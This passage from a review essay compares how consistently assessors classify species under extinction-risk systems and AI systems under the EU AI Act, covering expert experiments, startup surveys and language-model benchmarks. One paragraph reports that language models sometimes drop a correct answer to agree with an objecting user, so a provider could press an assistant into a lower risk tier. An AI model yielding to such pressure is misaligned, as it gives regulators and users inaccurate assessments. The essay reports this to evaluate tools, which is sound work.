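The biggest exception was the southern bluefin tuna, whose population was still very large but had fallen quickly. It was Critically Endangered under the Red List criteria, two tiers below the top in NatureServe's system, and the least threatened of all 55 species in Florida's. The systems probably disagreed because they combine evidence differently. A steep decline alone is enough for a high Red List category, but Florida's system adds up points for many characteristics, so several reassuring signs can outweigh one alarming one.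 Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the tuna and still put it at opposite ends of the scale if they used different rules.

The correlations might well be lower in everyday use. O'Grady and colleagues expected them to fall if different people worked from different information. The experiment with 18 assessors supports this, since agreement between the three systems was unpredictable and varied greatly from one assessor to another. The correlations may also depend on the type of species. An earlier study of Australian plants by Burgman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between the Red List and Florida systems, compared with 0.64 in O'Grady's sample. O'Grady and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the systems were originally designed for animals, though differences between assessors could also have contributed.

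### Do the tiers match extinctions?

None of these comparisons shows whether the tiers are right, because researchers need cases where they know what happened to test that. Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) used such cases in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, the test of extinct and surviving relatives mentioned earlier. Eight assessors classified 18 pairs of bird and mammal species.

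Having all eight assessors judge the same pairs tests consistency, and knowing the outcome for each pair makes it possible to test validity too. If all eight had ranked the survivor as the more endangered species, they would have agreed perfectly but been wrong. Pairing each extinct species with a relative also makes the comparison fairer than pairing it with a completely different kind of animal.

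Performance varied substantially between assessors. It improved when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the estimates and combined the assessors' judgements. The rankings then matched the outcome in 70–80% of pairs and contradicted it in 10–20%; the rest were presumably ties. The improvement suggests that some of the variation between assessors was random error, which combining judgements can reduce.

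That is a good result, but it comes from only 18 pairs, and the contradictions amount to two or three of them. The design also tests the order of the tiers more than the cut-offs between them. Rating the extinct species Vulnerable and the survivor Least Concern would put them in the right order, even if the extinct species should have been Critically Endangered. Akçakaya and colleagues are a little generous in writing that assessors "correctly classified" the extinct species as high-threat and the survivors as low-threat. They take the variation between assessors as a sign of how much guidelines and training matter.

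Their 2026 review also relies on the simulations in which species that went extinct had met the criteria early. Researchers model a population over time and calculate its Red List category near the start from its size, recent decline and number of subpopulations. They then continue the simulation to see whether the species goes extinct. In other simulations, criterion A still worked well when the data were highly uncertain.

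Simulations are useful because conservation work can't save a simulated species and so distort the test. But they mostly test the criteria, not the people using them. The software calculates a simulated lizard's decline by a fixed method, while real assessors may have to guess a species' decline from a map of lost forest. The simulations don't contradict the experiment with 18 assessors, because the criteria may work well with the right numbers even though assessors may enter very different ones.

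The Red List's defenders also point to its agreement with other ways of assessing extinction risk, though Akçakaya and colleagues accept that this isn't conclusive. O'Grady's study offers only modest support. It compared the three systems' rankings with computer models' estimates of each population's chance of extinction within 100 years, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.37. But those estimates were very uncertain, so even perfect criteria wouldn't have matched them closely.

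When a real species survives after being listed, its survival can't show that the listing was wrong, since the listing may have prompted people to protect it. *Analysing biodiversity and conservation knowledge products to support regional environmental assessments* describes how researchers still tried to learn from the record by comparing species' movements between categories with the extinction probabilities in criterion E. They examined all the world's birds from 1988 to 2004 and Australian species from 1750 to 2000.

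The observed rates were broadly as expected, except that far fewer Critically Endangered species went extinct than the criterion implied. The researchers suspected that conservation work, which concentrates on these species, explained the difference, and there is good evidence that it has saved a substantial number of them. But extinctions would also be fewer than expected if the other criteria put species in the top tier too readily. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the survivors would have died out without help.

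## Experiments in which people classify the same AI systems

The experiments with AI systems are harder to learn from than those with species. The most useful test would have several lawyers or compliance specialists independently classify the same well-documented AI systems under the final AI Act, but nobody appears to have published one as of early December 2026. The largest experiment used members of the public and frameworks with no legal force. The experiments that use the AI Act have few assessors, very short case descriptions, or experts who saw a suggested answer before giving their own.

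### Judging impact and autonomy

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports the largest experiment, a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The 361 participants, recruited in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, made 1,831 classifications. Each person read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a credit scorer or a program that finds icebergs in satellite images, and classified them using one of four frameworks.

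Frameworks A, B and C asked only about autonomy (how much the system does without human involvement) and impact (how much harm it could do). Framework D was an early version of one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its nine questions also covered the system's industry and the structure of its data, among other topics. None of the frameworks carries legal duties, but the answers to the impact question resemble risk tiers. Under framework C, for example, a high-impact system could lead to death or to serious risks to national security or civil rights, and a low-impact system presents little or no risk.

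Aiken counted a result as consistent if at least 65% of users gave a system the same level on a question. The best two frameworks were C and D, with consistent results for 44% and 51% of their system-question pairs. D's small lead came from its extra questions, some of which were easy. For example, most people can tell that a credit scorer belongs to the finance industry. On impact and autonomy alone, D's results were consistent for 43% of pairs.

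A result can be classed as "consistent" even when users often disagree. If 65% of users call a system high-impact and the rest split evenly between medium and low, two users picked at random would agree only 48% of the time. Around half of the results under the best frameworks fell short of the standard for consistency.

Users agreed most about Aegis, which detects incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them. Under frameworks B and C, 94% of pairs of users gave it the same impact level. Users agreed least about autonomy under framework A. One of the two systems with the lowest agreement scans video from a rescue aircraft and points out people who may be in trouble in the water, so that the crew can decide what to do. Only 28% of pairs gave it the same autonomy level. Framework A has four levels, so pairs choosing at random would have agreed about 25% of the time.

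In all four frameworks, users judged impact more consistently than autonomy. Under framework C, they were consistent about the impact of five of eight systems but about the autonomy of only two. This suggests that the Article 6(3) exemption in the AI Act may be hard to apply consistently, because it partly depends on a similar judgement about how far a system replaces or influences a human assessment.

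Aiken suggests that descriptive labels help people classify systems consistently. Framework C called its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". However, consistency on autonomy differed mainly between framework A and the other two, and framework B's labels ("significant", "some" and "minimal") were as vague as A's. B and C also had shorter definitions than A, and three autonomy levels instead of four. Fewer levels raise agreement even among people who guess.

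### How far to trust the survey

The users weren't experts. Only 13% reported high familiarity with AI, and the average user finished the survey in under 11 minutes. A professional assessor with a week and a full set of technical documents might do much better.

The survey contains a little evidence against this. Users who said they knew more about AI didn't match the expert labels more often. Aiken also got responses from 11 US government officials, who matched the expert labels on 58% of ratings, compared with 52% for the public. The officials were consistent on 42% of ratings, and they too were more consistent on impact (57%) than on autonomy (29%). But only four to six officials rated each system, so one person's answer could decide whether a result counted as consistent.

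The expert labels weren't fully reliable either. Usually three to five experts classified each system. They sometimes disagreed, and the researchers combined their answers into a single label without complete knowledge of the system. Aiken therefore treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency. For example, Caster predicts harmful drug interactions, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. Under framework D, 76% of users rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts' label was low. The users may have agreed on a wrong answer, or the experts' label may have been debatable.

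Some of the disagreement probably came from gaps in the descriptions. The OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a summary of the experiment, notes that classifications varied more when a description gave no specific use. Users may have filled the gaps with what they had heard elsewhere. One system, for example, scores the quality of face photographs for developers of facial recognition, and 64% of users thought it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suspects that news coverage of facial recognition in general influenced them.

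### Do rubrics and decision trees help?

The survey's most convincing result concerns a rubric, a short table summarising the levels of framework A. Half of the people using that framework could consult the rubric while they classified each system, and the others had to rely on having read the framework beforehand. People without the rubric were less consistent and matched the expert labels significantly less often. The rubric was assigned at random, so it probably caused the difference. It didn't help with everything, though, since the 28% agreement on the rescue system came from people who had it.

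A decision tree gives more help than a rubric, because the assessor works through the rules one question at a time. *Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested a tree based on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The tree has 20 questions, and an assessor has to answer at most 12 of them to reach one of four tiers. The 16 participants worked in AI-related fields, and seven had legal backgrounds. Each classified four cases using only the draft's rules, then four different cases using the tree.

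There were eight cases in total, each described in about a sentence. The researchers called four of them obvious, because the draft itself discussed them:

- a spam filter (minimal risk)
- a system that converses with people (limited risk)
- emotion recognition used on patients (high risk)
- remote biometric identification of political protesters (prohibited)

The other four came from articles that described them as difficult. They were a device that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep them driving, social robots for autistic children, automatic speech transcription, and software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend.

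| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Alpha on obvious cases, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Alpha on obvious cases, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Alpha on obvious cases, other backgrounds | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Alpha on hard cases, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Alpha on hard cases, legal background | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Alpha on hard cases, other backgrounds | 0.16 | −0.03 |

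The tree seems to have helped people without legal training agree about obvious cases. But they agreed less about hard cases when they used it, and participants with legal backgrounds agreed less about both kinds. Hanif and colleagues suggest that legal experts already have a good intuitive sense of where a case belongs, and that using the tree makes them agree less.

These differences are too small to support much of a theory. Eight people classified each case without the tree and the other eight with it, which gives 32 answers on obvious cases in each round. The increase in accuracy is therefore just two more correct answers, one from a participant with a legal background and one from a participant without. The alphas for participants with legal backgrounds are based on 14 answers each. Hanif's (2023) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*,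 describes the improvement as "slight", which seems right.

Another problem is that every participant used the tree second, after practising on four cases without it. As Hanif and colleagues acknowledge, learning from the first round could explain some or all of the improvement on obvious cases. Learning doesn't explain why agreement fell on hard cases, but tiredness or chance might. If half the participants had used the tree first, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of practice.

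The results without the tree may be more informative than the comparison. People who worked in AI-related fields and had the rules in front of them gave the wrong answer about a third of the time on cases the researchers considered obvious. Every alpha in the table is also well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

However, the participants had little information to work with, and some answered quickly. One with a legal background classified the first four cases in 57 seconds. One of the "correct" answers is also debatable. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024), a fuller account of the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, lists emotion recognition among the main changes to Annex III between the draft and the final Act. The draft may therefore have given less support for classifying emotion recognition as high-risk than their answer key implies.

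The hard cases have a similar problem, because the researchers' answer key gives two possible tiers for two of them, the robots and the transcription software. Perfect agreement on these cases would only have shown that everyone made the same arbitrary choice.

### What people disagree about

The first question in the tree is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. Assessors have to make this judgement, one of the vaguest in the scheme, before answering anything more specific. One participant asked when harm becomes "significant". Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

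Participants disagreed about the purpose of the truck driver's device. Some thought it should be prohibited because pushing tired people to keep driving violated their dignity and distorted their behaviour. Others thought it would benefit drivers and employers, and put it in the high-risk tier as a workplace tool. The dispute over the reoffending software was partly about who counts as "vulnerable". The draft banned systems that exploit vulnerable groups, and some participants with legal backgrounds thought that people with criminal records were such a group. Everyone agreed that the transcription system was neither prohibited nor high-risk, but they disagreed about whether it interacted with people and so needed a transparency notice.

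More information would probably have settled some of these disputes. Participants asked for details such as the type of data, the output and the purpose of the system. An actual provider would know these things, so providers may disagree less often than the participants did.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people who did have this knowledge. They built an online questionnaire based on the final AI Act and asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to classify AI systems. In the first phase, they watched 11 employees classify systems from their own work, including software that detects fights on trains and software that manages heating in buildings. In the second phase, 67 employees used the questionnaire on their own.

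Of the 67 participants, 21 said they had trouble with particular questions. Nine of these had trouble with the question of whether product safety law puts the system in the high-risk tier under Annex I. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of any of 20 laws. An engineer may know what a machine does without knowing which inspections the law requires for it.

Employees also struggled with the Act's terms, including "AI system". "Safety component" was especially difficult because the AI Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery law, so someone who knows the term from machinery law could apply the wrong definition without noticing. One of the systems in the first phase estimated voltages in local power grids. Software like this can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the electricity supply, but not if it only helps engineers plan.

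Probably more than 21 of the 67 people had problems, because that count includes only those who noticed a difficulty and reported it. In the observed sessions, several people misread the questions about prohibited practices and considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was intended to do. A person working alone could make the same mistake and finish the questionnaire without noticing.

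The study can't measure how often assessors agree, because each employee classified a different system. Schnitzer and colleagues could easily have tested agreement by asking two people from the same project to classify their system separately. This would have been more realistic than asking strangers to read a one-sentence description, although the two might share misunderstandings.

The researchers also finished collecting data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025. The Commission's later draft guidelines on high-risk systems contain many worked examples, which could help, since employees using the questionnaire opened examples and definitions more than any other form of help. The guidelines may have made some of these difficulties less common, but nobody seems to have repeated the study.

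### Tests with experts

Two studies from Nokia Bell Labs provide some evidence on how much specialists agree about the AI Act. In both, researchers used the language model GPT-4 to list possible uses of a technology and classify each one under the Act, then asked people to check the results.

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had three compliance experts rate each of a set of facial recognition uses. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.49, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. The experts saw the model's label for each use, which probably raised their agreement, since two people who are unsure about a case may both accept the label they are shown.

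In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024), nine people with legal backgrounds classified uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. They agreed fully on 48% of the uses. Full agreement is less likely in larger groups. If each person has an independent 90% chance of giving the usual answer, all of them will give it 73% of the time in a group of three but only 39% of the time in a group of nine. The 48% figure therefore can't be compared directly with the agreement between pairs of users in Aiken's survey.

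A possible use on a list is also easier to classify than a product because it has one clear purpose, unlike many real systems, but harder because it comes without the documentation that an assessor would normally consult.

The newest test, reported in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026), used real systems. Five AI ethics experts assessed two open-source systems with the help of a software tool that had extracted facts from each system's documentation and proposed a risk level. The experts also gave their own judgment of the risk level.

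All five experts said that the first system, which ranks job applicants' CVs, was high-risk. The second system identifies organs and other structures in medical scans and estimates facts about the patient's body. The tool called it high-risk because it treated this as biometric categorisation, which means using data about people's bodies to sort them into groups. Three experts agreed that the system was high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts gave the same answer.

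The experts mostly agreed on the facts. The tool proposed 15 facts about the two systems, and a majority of the experts accepted every one. But two experts commented that the documentation for the medical system wasn't enough to support the rule on biometric categorisation, and one of them still rated the system high-risk while the other didn't. The AI Act has no equivalent of the Red List's Data Deficient category, so a provider who can't tell which tier applies still has to choose one.

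This experiment is too small to show how often experts disagree. None of the five was a lawyer, and all saw the tool's answer first. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also chose the medical system because its classification was open to dispute. As with the hard cases in Hanif's experiment, the result confirms that such cases exist but does not show how common they are. Surveys of companies' actual AI systems give a better idea of how common they are, although these surveys usually rely on one team's judgement.

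The CV ranker clearly matches the Annex III list. The medical system is harder to classify because it might be high-risk under the biometrics rules, high-risk under medical device law, or not high-risk, and an expert would need to understand all three possibilities to classify it properly.

### Classifying rules instead of systems

People can agree fairly well about the AI Act when they don't have to apply it to a system. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three groups: those that address risks specific to AI, those that call for setting up a process, and those that call for documentation. Fleiss' kappa was 0.69, higher than any agreement score in the experiments on the Act described above.

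This task lacked several usual sources of disagreement. The raters all had the complete text of each requirement, so no facts were missing. They didn't have to decide what a product was for or how much it influenced a human decision. Unlike a provider, they had no stake in the answer.

The raters first classified 21 of the 87 requirements, discussed their differences and revised the instructions. They repeated this until kappa reached at least 0.61 for every group, and then classified all 87. The final score therefore includes 21 requirements they had already discussed, and would probably have been lower on an entirely new set.

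The raters still disagreed most about the requirements on AI risks, which needed the most expert judgement. Kappa was 0.61 for these requirements, compared with 0.73 for those on documentation, and one pair of raters scored only 0.46 on the AI risk requirements. All four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution, and a lawyer might read the same requirements differently. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that agreement among such similar raters shows that people can apply the instructions consistently but doesn't show that they are applying them correctly.

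Applying rules to cases seems harder, even when the rules are simpler than the AI Act's. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) compared how two people applied Australian universities' policies on generative AI to the same 75 cases. They chose among five verdicts, ranging from permitted to clearly prohibited, and agreed on 57% of cases (kappa about 0.40). They agreed on 88% of cases (kappa 0.82) on the narrower matter of disclosure.

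Of the two people's 32 disagreements about the verdict, 21 were over two distinctions. In 11 cases, one person saw a potential breach of the policy where the other saw clearly prohibited conduct. In 10 more, one found the policy too unclear to give an answer, while the other thought it allowed the use under certain conditions. They had read the same rules and cases but differed over how clear a rule must be to decide a case.

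## Surveys of real AI systems and classification by language models

Several German teams have tried to assign risk tiers to long lists of real AI products. The first survey, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), covered 106 systems and left 40% of them without a tier. appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in European industry, took the systems from a public library of examples it had built for a government-funded project. It classified them mainly under the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

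The team classified 19 systems as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited. It couldn't decide whether the other 42 were high-risk, so the true high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

The unclear systems were concentrated in certain kinds of work. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten systems were unclear. In human resources, only one of the ten was unclear and the other nine were high-risk, while in marketing and sales 13 of the 14 were low-risk. Two assessors might therefore disagree often at a bank but rarely at a marketing company.

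appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk tier when in doubt, to be safe. But after talking to the European institutions, it reported that most of the unclear systems could belong in the lower tier. If it was right about both, companies and officials would have put many of the same 42 systems in different tiers.

### Which terms caused the doubt

Four parts of the draft accounted for 35 of the 42 unclear systems. Law enforcement was the largest, with 13. The draft covered AI that assesses a person's risk of offending for law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". The law requires banks to look for money laundering, and appliedAI couldn't tell whether this meant they were acting on the authorities' behalf. It had the same doubt about software that checks employees' travel expenses, because breaking financial rules can be a crime.

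Another 12 systems raised questions about product safety law, often over the term "safety component". One system uses cameras beside a railway line to find damage on passing freight trains. The cameras aren't part of the trains or the railway, but if the software misses serious damage, it could lead to an accident. Another AI system designed a bracket that anchors car seats and seat belts. The bracket matters for safety, but the AI isn't part of the car. appliedAI also asked whether a system is still a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the system failed.

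The classification of five systems was unclear because the draft's employment section covered allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, but didn't define "task". One was a food company's chatbot, which learns customers' tastes, recommends recipes and can explain how to peel a pineapple. Another predicts how much gas pubs will need for their drinks, which helps determine delivery drivers' routes. The data it uses about individual behaviour concerns pub owners and their customers, not the drivers.

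The last five concerned critical infrastructure. appliedAI didn't know whether to use the German or the European definition. German law sets thresholds, such as 500,000 users for an intelligent transport system, and other countries may set different ones. The same software could then be high-risk in one member state but not in another.

Some of the unclear cases are less doubtful than others. appliedAI concludes that a cooking chatbot is probably not high-risk when somebody uses it privately, but still counts it among the 40% of systems that were unclear. The true high-risk share was therefore probably well below 58%. appliedAI also acknowledges that some descriptions lacked detail, and that more information might have reduced the number of unclear cases.

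Better drafting could have settled others. In November 2022, the Council proposed specifying that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. According to appliedAI, this would have moved one of its 19 high-risk systems and at least one of the unclear ones to the low-risk tier.

The team didn't always apply the same doubts to similar systems. It classified one bank's anti-money-laundering system as high-risk because the system assesses whether someone has committed a crime. It classified a similar fraud detection system as unclear because the financial institution might not be acting on behalf of the authorities. That doubt also applies to the bank's system, and the published reasons don't explain the difference. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a single team can classify similar systems inconsistently.

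appliedAI encouraged officials at the European institutions to classify the unclear cases themselves, and asked, "Do different people agree with each other?" The survey couldn't answer this, because it published only one set of labels.

### A second team and a larger database

Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, worked with experts in computer science and law to classify a different list of systems, made up of German AI products and projects, under the 2021 draft. They found that the Act would regulate about 30% of these systems and that the rest would be low-risk. They also reported that it was often unclear whether some provisions applied to a particular case.

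The systems came from the website of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-funded forum for AI research and industry. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) explains that the platform showcases scientific and industrial projects and doesn't focus on government uses. The platform probably lists few systems for police, border guards or courts, which would make the high-risk share look smaller than it is. Hauer and colleagues accept that their list isn't representative and call the result a first assessment.

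The *Risk Classification Database* (2024), from appliedAI's non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, combines 535 of these systems with appliedAI's original 106. It classifies almost three in ten of the 641 systems as high-risk and about one in ten as unclear. If the original 42 unclear systems kept that label, only about 20 of the 535 new ones are unclear, or roughly 4%, compared with 40% of the original 106.

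The difference might be due to the systems or to the people who classified them. Many systems in the database fall under medical device law, which may be easier to recognise than task allocation. But Hauer's team may have been more willing to settle doubtful cases. Each team classified only its own batch, so there is no way to separate these explanations using the database. If each had also labelled 50 of the other's systems, the database would be the best available evidence of how often separate teams agree.

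The institute says that the database can help providers and authorities reach the same view. A company could look up a similar product and compare the reasoning. However, the institute also lists several limitations:

- Both teams worked from drafts, before lawmakers added the Article 6(3) exemption, so some of the high-risk systems might now qualify for it.
- The sample is biased towards Germany and towards industry.
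- Some descriptions are too short to support a clear answer.
- Machine translation may have introduced errors, and the classifications may contain human ones.

One stated limitation also seems out of date. The institute says the database leaves out specific industries such as medicine, which was true of the first batch, but it also reports many systems related to medical devices.

### A quarter of German AI startups

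The appliedAI Institute for Europe then carried out a much larger survey under the final Act. This is the 2026 study that provided the shift-planning example. It covered 628 German startups with 2,451 uses of AI. The institute couldn't classify 69 of the startups. It classified 142 of the other 559 as high-risk (25.4%), 147 as having only transparency duties (26.3%) and 270 as low-risk (48.3%). None of the 559 had a prohibited system.

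The institute left the 69 unclear startups out of its percentages. With them included, the high-risk share is between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the 69 are high-risk. This range is much narrower than the first survey's 18% to 58%. The final Act may be clearer than the draft, but the method also hides some uncertainty, because the institute gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. A startup with one clearly high-risk product therefore counts as high-risk, even if the tiers of its other products are unclear.

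Many of the remaining doubts were about how customers would use a product. One startup's software for predicting problems with lithium-ion batteries could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in certain regulated products. Software that predicts when a factory machine will need repairs may be low-risk, but the same method might be high-risk for wind turbines. Another startup's AI agent scans the news for important events, and the institute couldn't tell whether it only finds existing articles or writes new text, which would bring transparency duties.

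The institute concludes that the high-risk share "significantly exceeds" the European Commission's 2021 estimate, which was 5% to 15% of AI applications. But the institute counted startups rather than applications, and the startups had about four uses each. If every use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). A high-risk share of 25% among startups is therefore compatible with a share of applications near the bottom of the Commission's range.

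The share of uses that are high-risk is probably higher than 7%, because a startup's products tend to resemble each other. For example, a company that makes one hiring tool may well make others. The institute labelled each use separately, so it could have published the actual figure.

Ignoring the Article 6(3) exemption also raises the result, since some of the 142 startups might qualify for it. The institute didn't consider the exemption because there was no official guidance on it until the European Commission later published draft guidelines. The survey also covers only young companies built around AI, which may not be typical of all businesses that make or use AI. It shows that high-risk startups are common in Germany, but not that the Commission's estimate was wrong.

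### Five models and two reviewers

The institute relied on language models for most of the work. A version of GPT-4o with web search first described each startup's products from its website, including their purpose, sector, users and data. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral then read each description and chose one of seven labels. The institute's lawyers and AI experts had set out the Act's rules in a prompt that all five models used. The label with the most votes won, and ties went to the lower tier.

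Two human reviewers then checked the results independently. If both accepted the models' label, it became final. Otherwise, they discussed the case and chose the "most reasonable" label. The table compares the models' labels with the final ones, after the institute merged the different kinds of high-risk label.

| Final label | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk | Total |
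|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The reviewers' labels matched the models' labels for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. That gives a kappa of about 0.84, higher than in any of the experiments in which people applied the Act to AI systems. But the reviewers saw the models' label before they gave their own opinion, so the figure mostly measures how often they accepted it. The figure also excludes the 69 startups that nobody could classify.

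The reviewers changed 58 labels, 57 of them to a lower tier. The models had classified 49 of the 270 low-risk startups as high-risk, along with six that had only transparency duties. Without the reviewers, the high-risk share would have been about 35% instead of 25%, a large difference for a national authority planning how many inspectors to hire.

Counting each startup by its riskiest use probably made this worse. Small error rates add up, as they do under the Red List's rule that any one criterion is enough. If the models misclassified 5% of low-risk uses as high-risk, and these errors were independent, about 19% of low-risk startups with four uses would end up in the high-risk tier. The actual figure was 18%. The models may therefore have been considerably more accurate about individual products than about whole startups.

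The reviewers moved no startups up into the high-risk tier. Perhaps the models missed none, or perhaps the reviewers were less likely to question a lower-risk label. They may also not have seen every use case. The institute says in one place that its experts reviewed every classification, and in another that two reviewers checked "600-plus use cases", although there were 2,451. If they checked only the use case that the models rated riskiest at each startup, they could have missed a high-risk one that the models had wrongly labelled low-risk.

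The study doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed before discussing a case, or how often the five models agreed with each other. The institute says it chose a simple procedure because it wanted an exploratory map of the market and wasn't certifying products.

The five models all read the same summary and the same prompt, so an important fact missing from the summary would probably mislead all of them. Using five models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, if each model chose correctly between two tiers 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

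### Scores on generated scenarios

Researchers can test a model more quickly if they already have a set of labelled cases. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write 339 short scenarios and a smaller one, Mistral Small 3.2, to classify them. The smaller model had access to relevant articles of the Act. The researchers told the first model which tier each scenario should fit and used that tier as the correct answer, rather than asking lawyers to label the scenarios.

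In the table below, recall is the share of a tier's scenarios that the model labelled correctly. Precision is the share of the model's labels for that tier that were correct. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

| Tier | Scenarios | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
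| Minimal | 99 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The model classified 71% of the scenarios correctly overall. It did well on the top two tiers but correctly identified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. Judging by the figures, it labelled most of the others limited-risk. Davvetas and colleagues say this is because the Act doesn't clearly define the two lower tiers.

The way the researchers set up the test may also be responsible. Under the Act, transparency duties depend on specific features, such as whether a system talks to people. Davvetas and colleagues also linked the limited tier to the Act's data governance rules, which apply to high-risk systems, and defined the tier more vaguely than the Act does, as covering systems in or near critical domains whose potential harm is small or manageable. They also asked the model to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, which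 could make almost any system seem to need some regulation.

The high scores on the top two tiers are also hard to interpret. One prohibited scenario describes a "subconscious influence engine" that uses hidden audio to make shoppers buy expensive products without being aware of it. A real seller would be more likely to call this "in-store audio optimisation". A model could classify the generated scenario correctly by matching its words to the Act's ban on subliminal techniques, without having to work out what an ambiguously described product does.

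Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. The researchers mention a scenario about manipulating social media content to influence how people vote. They generated it as a high-risk example, but it might be prohibited. A model that classified it as prohibited would lose a point even if that were the better legal answer.

Scores on generated scenarios show that one model can often recover the tier that another model was told to write about. They are a useful check that a system can find and apply the Act's more explicit rules, but they don't show how often it would agree with lawyers about real products. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the scenarios. The results also come from one small model in a deliberately simple setup, so they are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

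### Newer models, repeated runs and reworded descriptions

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested newer models on a broader range of knowledge about the Act. It compared five specialised assistants with three general-purpose systems, two of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 110 questions, most of them written by experts. Only two of the specialised assistants consistently did better than the general-purpose systems, so a company can't assume that a product sold for regulatory work will give better answers.

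The test doesn't directly measure whether an assistant can assign tiers. One of the hard questions involves a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts another company's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. The assistant has to identify which parts of the Act the contractor should read to classify the system and its own role, and say whether the contractor must assess the effects on fundamental rights. An assistant could get full marks without saying whether the system is high-risk.

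The method could still be useful for testing tier assignments. In the "hard mode", the assistant receives a long conversation before the question. After it answers, a simulated user objects that the answer may contain hallucinations, and the researchers score the assistant's second answer. Virgolin and colleagues included this step because language models sometimes abandon a correct answer to agree with a user. A provider who wanted a lower tier could pressure an assistant in the same way, by objecting to each "high-risk" answer until the assistant changed it.

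As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model gives the same AI Act tier when someone runs it again or rewords the description. Research on other tasks gives reason to expect some variation. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in public services, reviews evidence that models' outputs can change with the prompt, the run and the configuration, even when overall performance stays about the same. Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on individual systems. Two models that each classify 90% of systems correctly could disagree on as many as 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different ones.

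A researcher could easily test a model's consistency by giving it the same 100 descriptions ten times and counting how many changed tier. However, if many companies relied on the same consistent model, they would share its errors.

Rewording is harder to test, because some changes in wording should change the tier. A model should assign a different tier if the new description of a shift planner says that it no longer uses punctuality scores, but not if the description merely calls those scores "reliability insights". A good test would need both kinds of change, and lawyers would have to agree beforehand on which changes should affect the tier.

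## Disagreements over the class of a medical device

Makers of medical software have had to use Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation to determine their products' risk class since the Regulation took effect in May 2021. Like the AI Act's high-risk rules, Rule 11 depends on the purpose the maker states and often on how much a person relies on the software's output. Unlike those rules, it is already in force, and EU law has procedures for settling disputes about it.

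The manufacturer first chooses the device's class, and a notified body checks the choice if it is IIa or higher. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules, member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the existing Regulation. The Commission complains of "diverging practices across the EU" and attributes them partly to uneven oversight of these bodies. But the complaint covers everything that notified bodies check, including clinical evidence, so we can't tell from it how often they disagree about a device's class.

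### How Rule 11 classes software

Most medical software never touches a patient. The main danger is that somebody will act on wrong, incomplete or late information, so Rule 11 classes software by the harm that could follow:

- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa.
- It is class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
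- It is class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors the body is class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
- All other software is class I.

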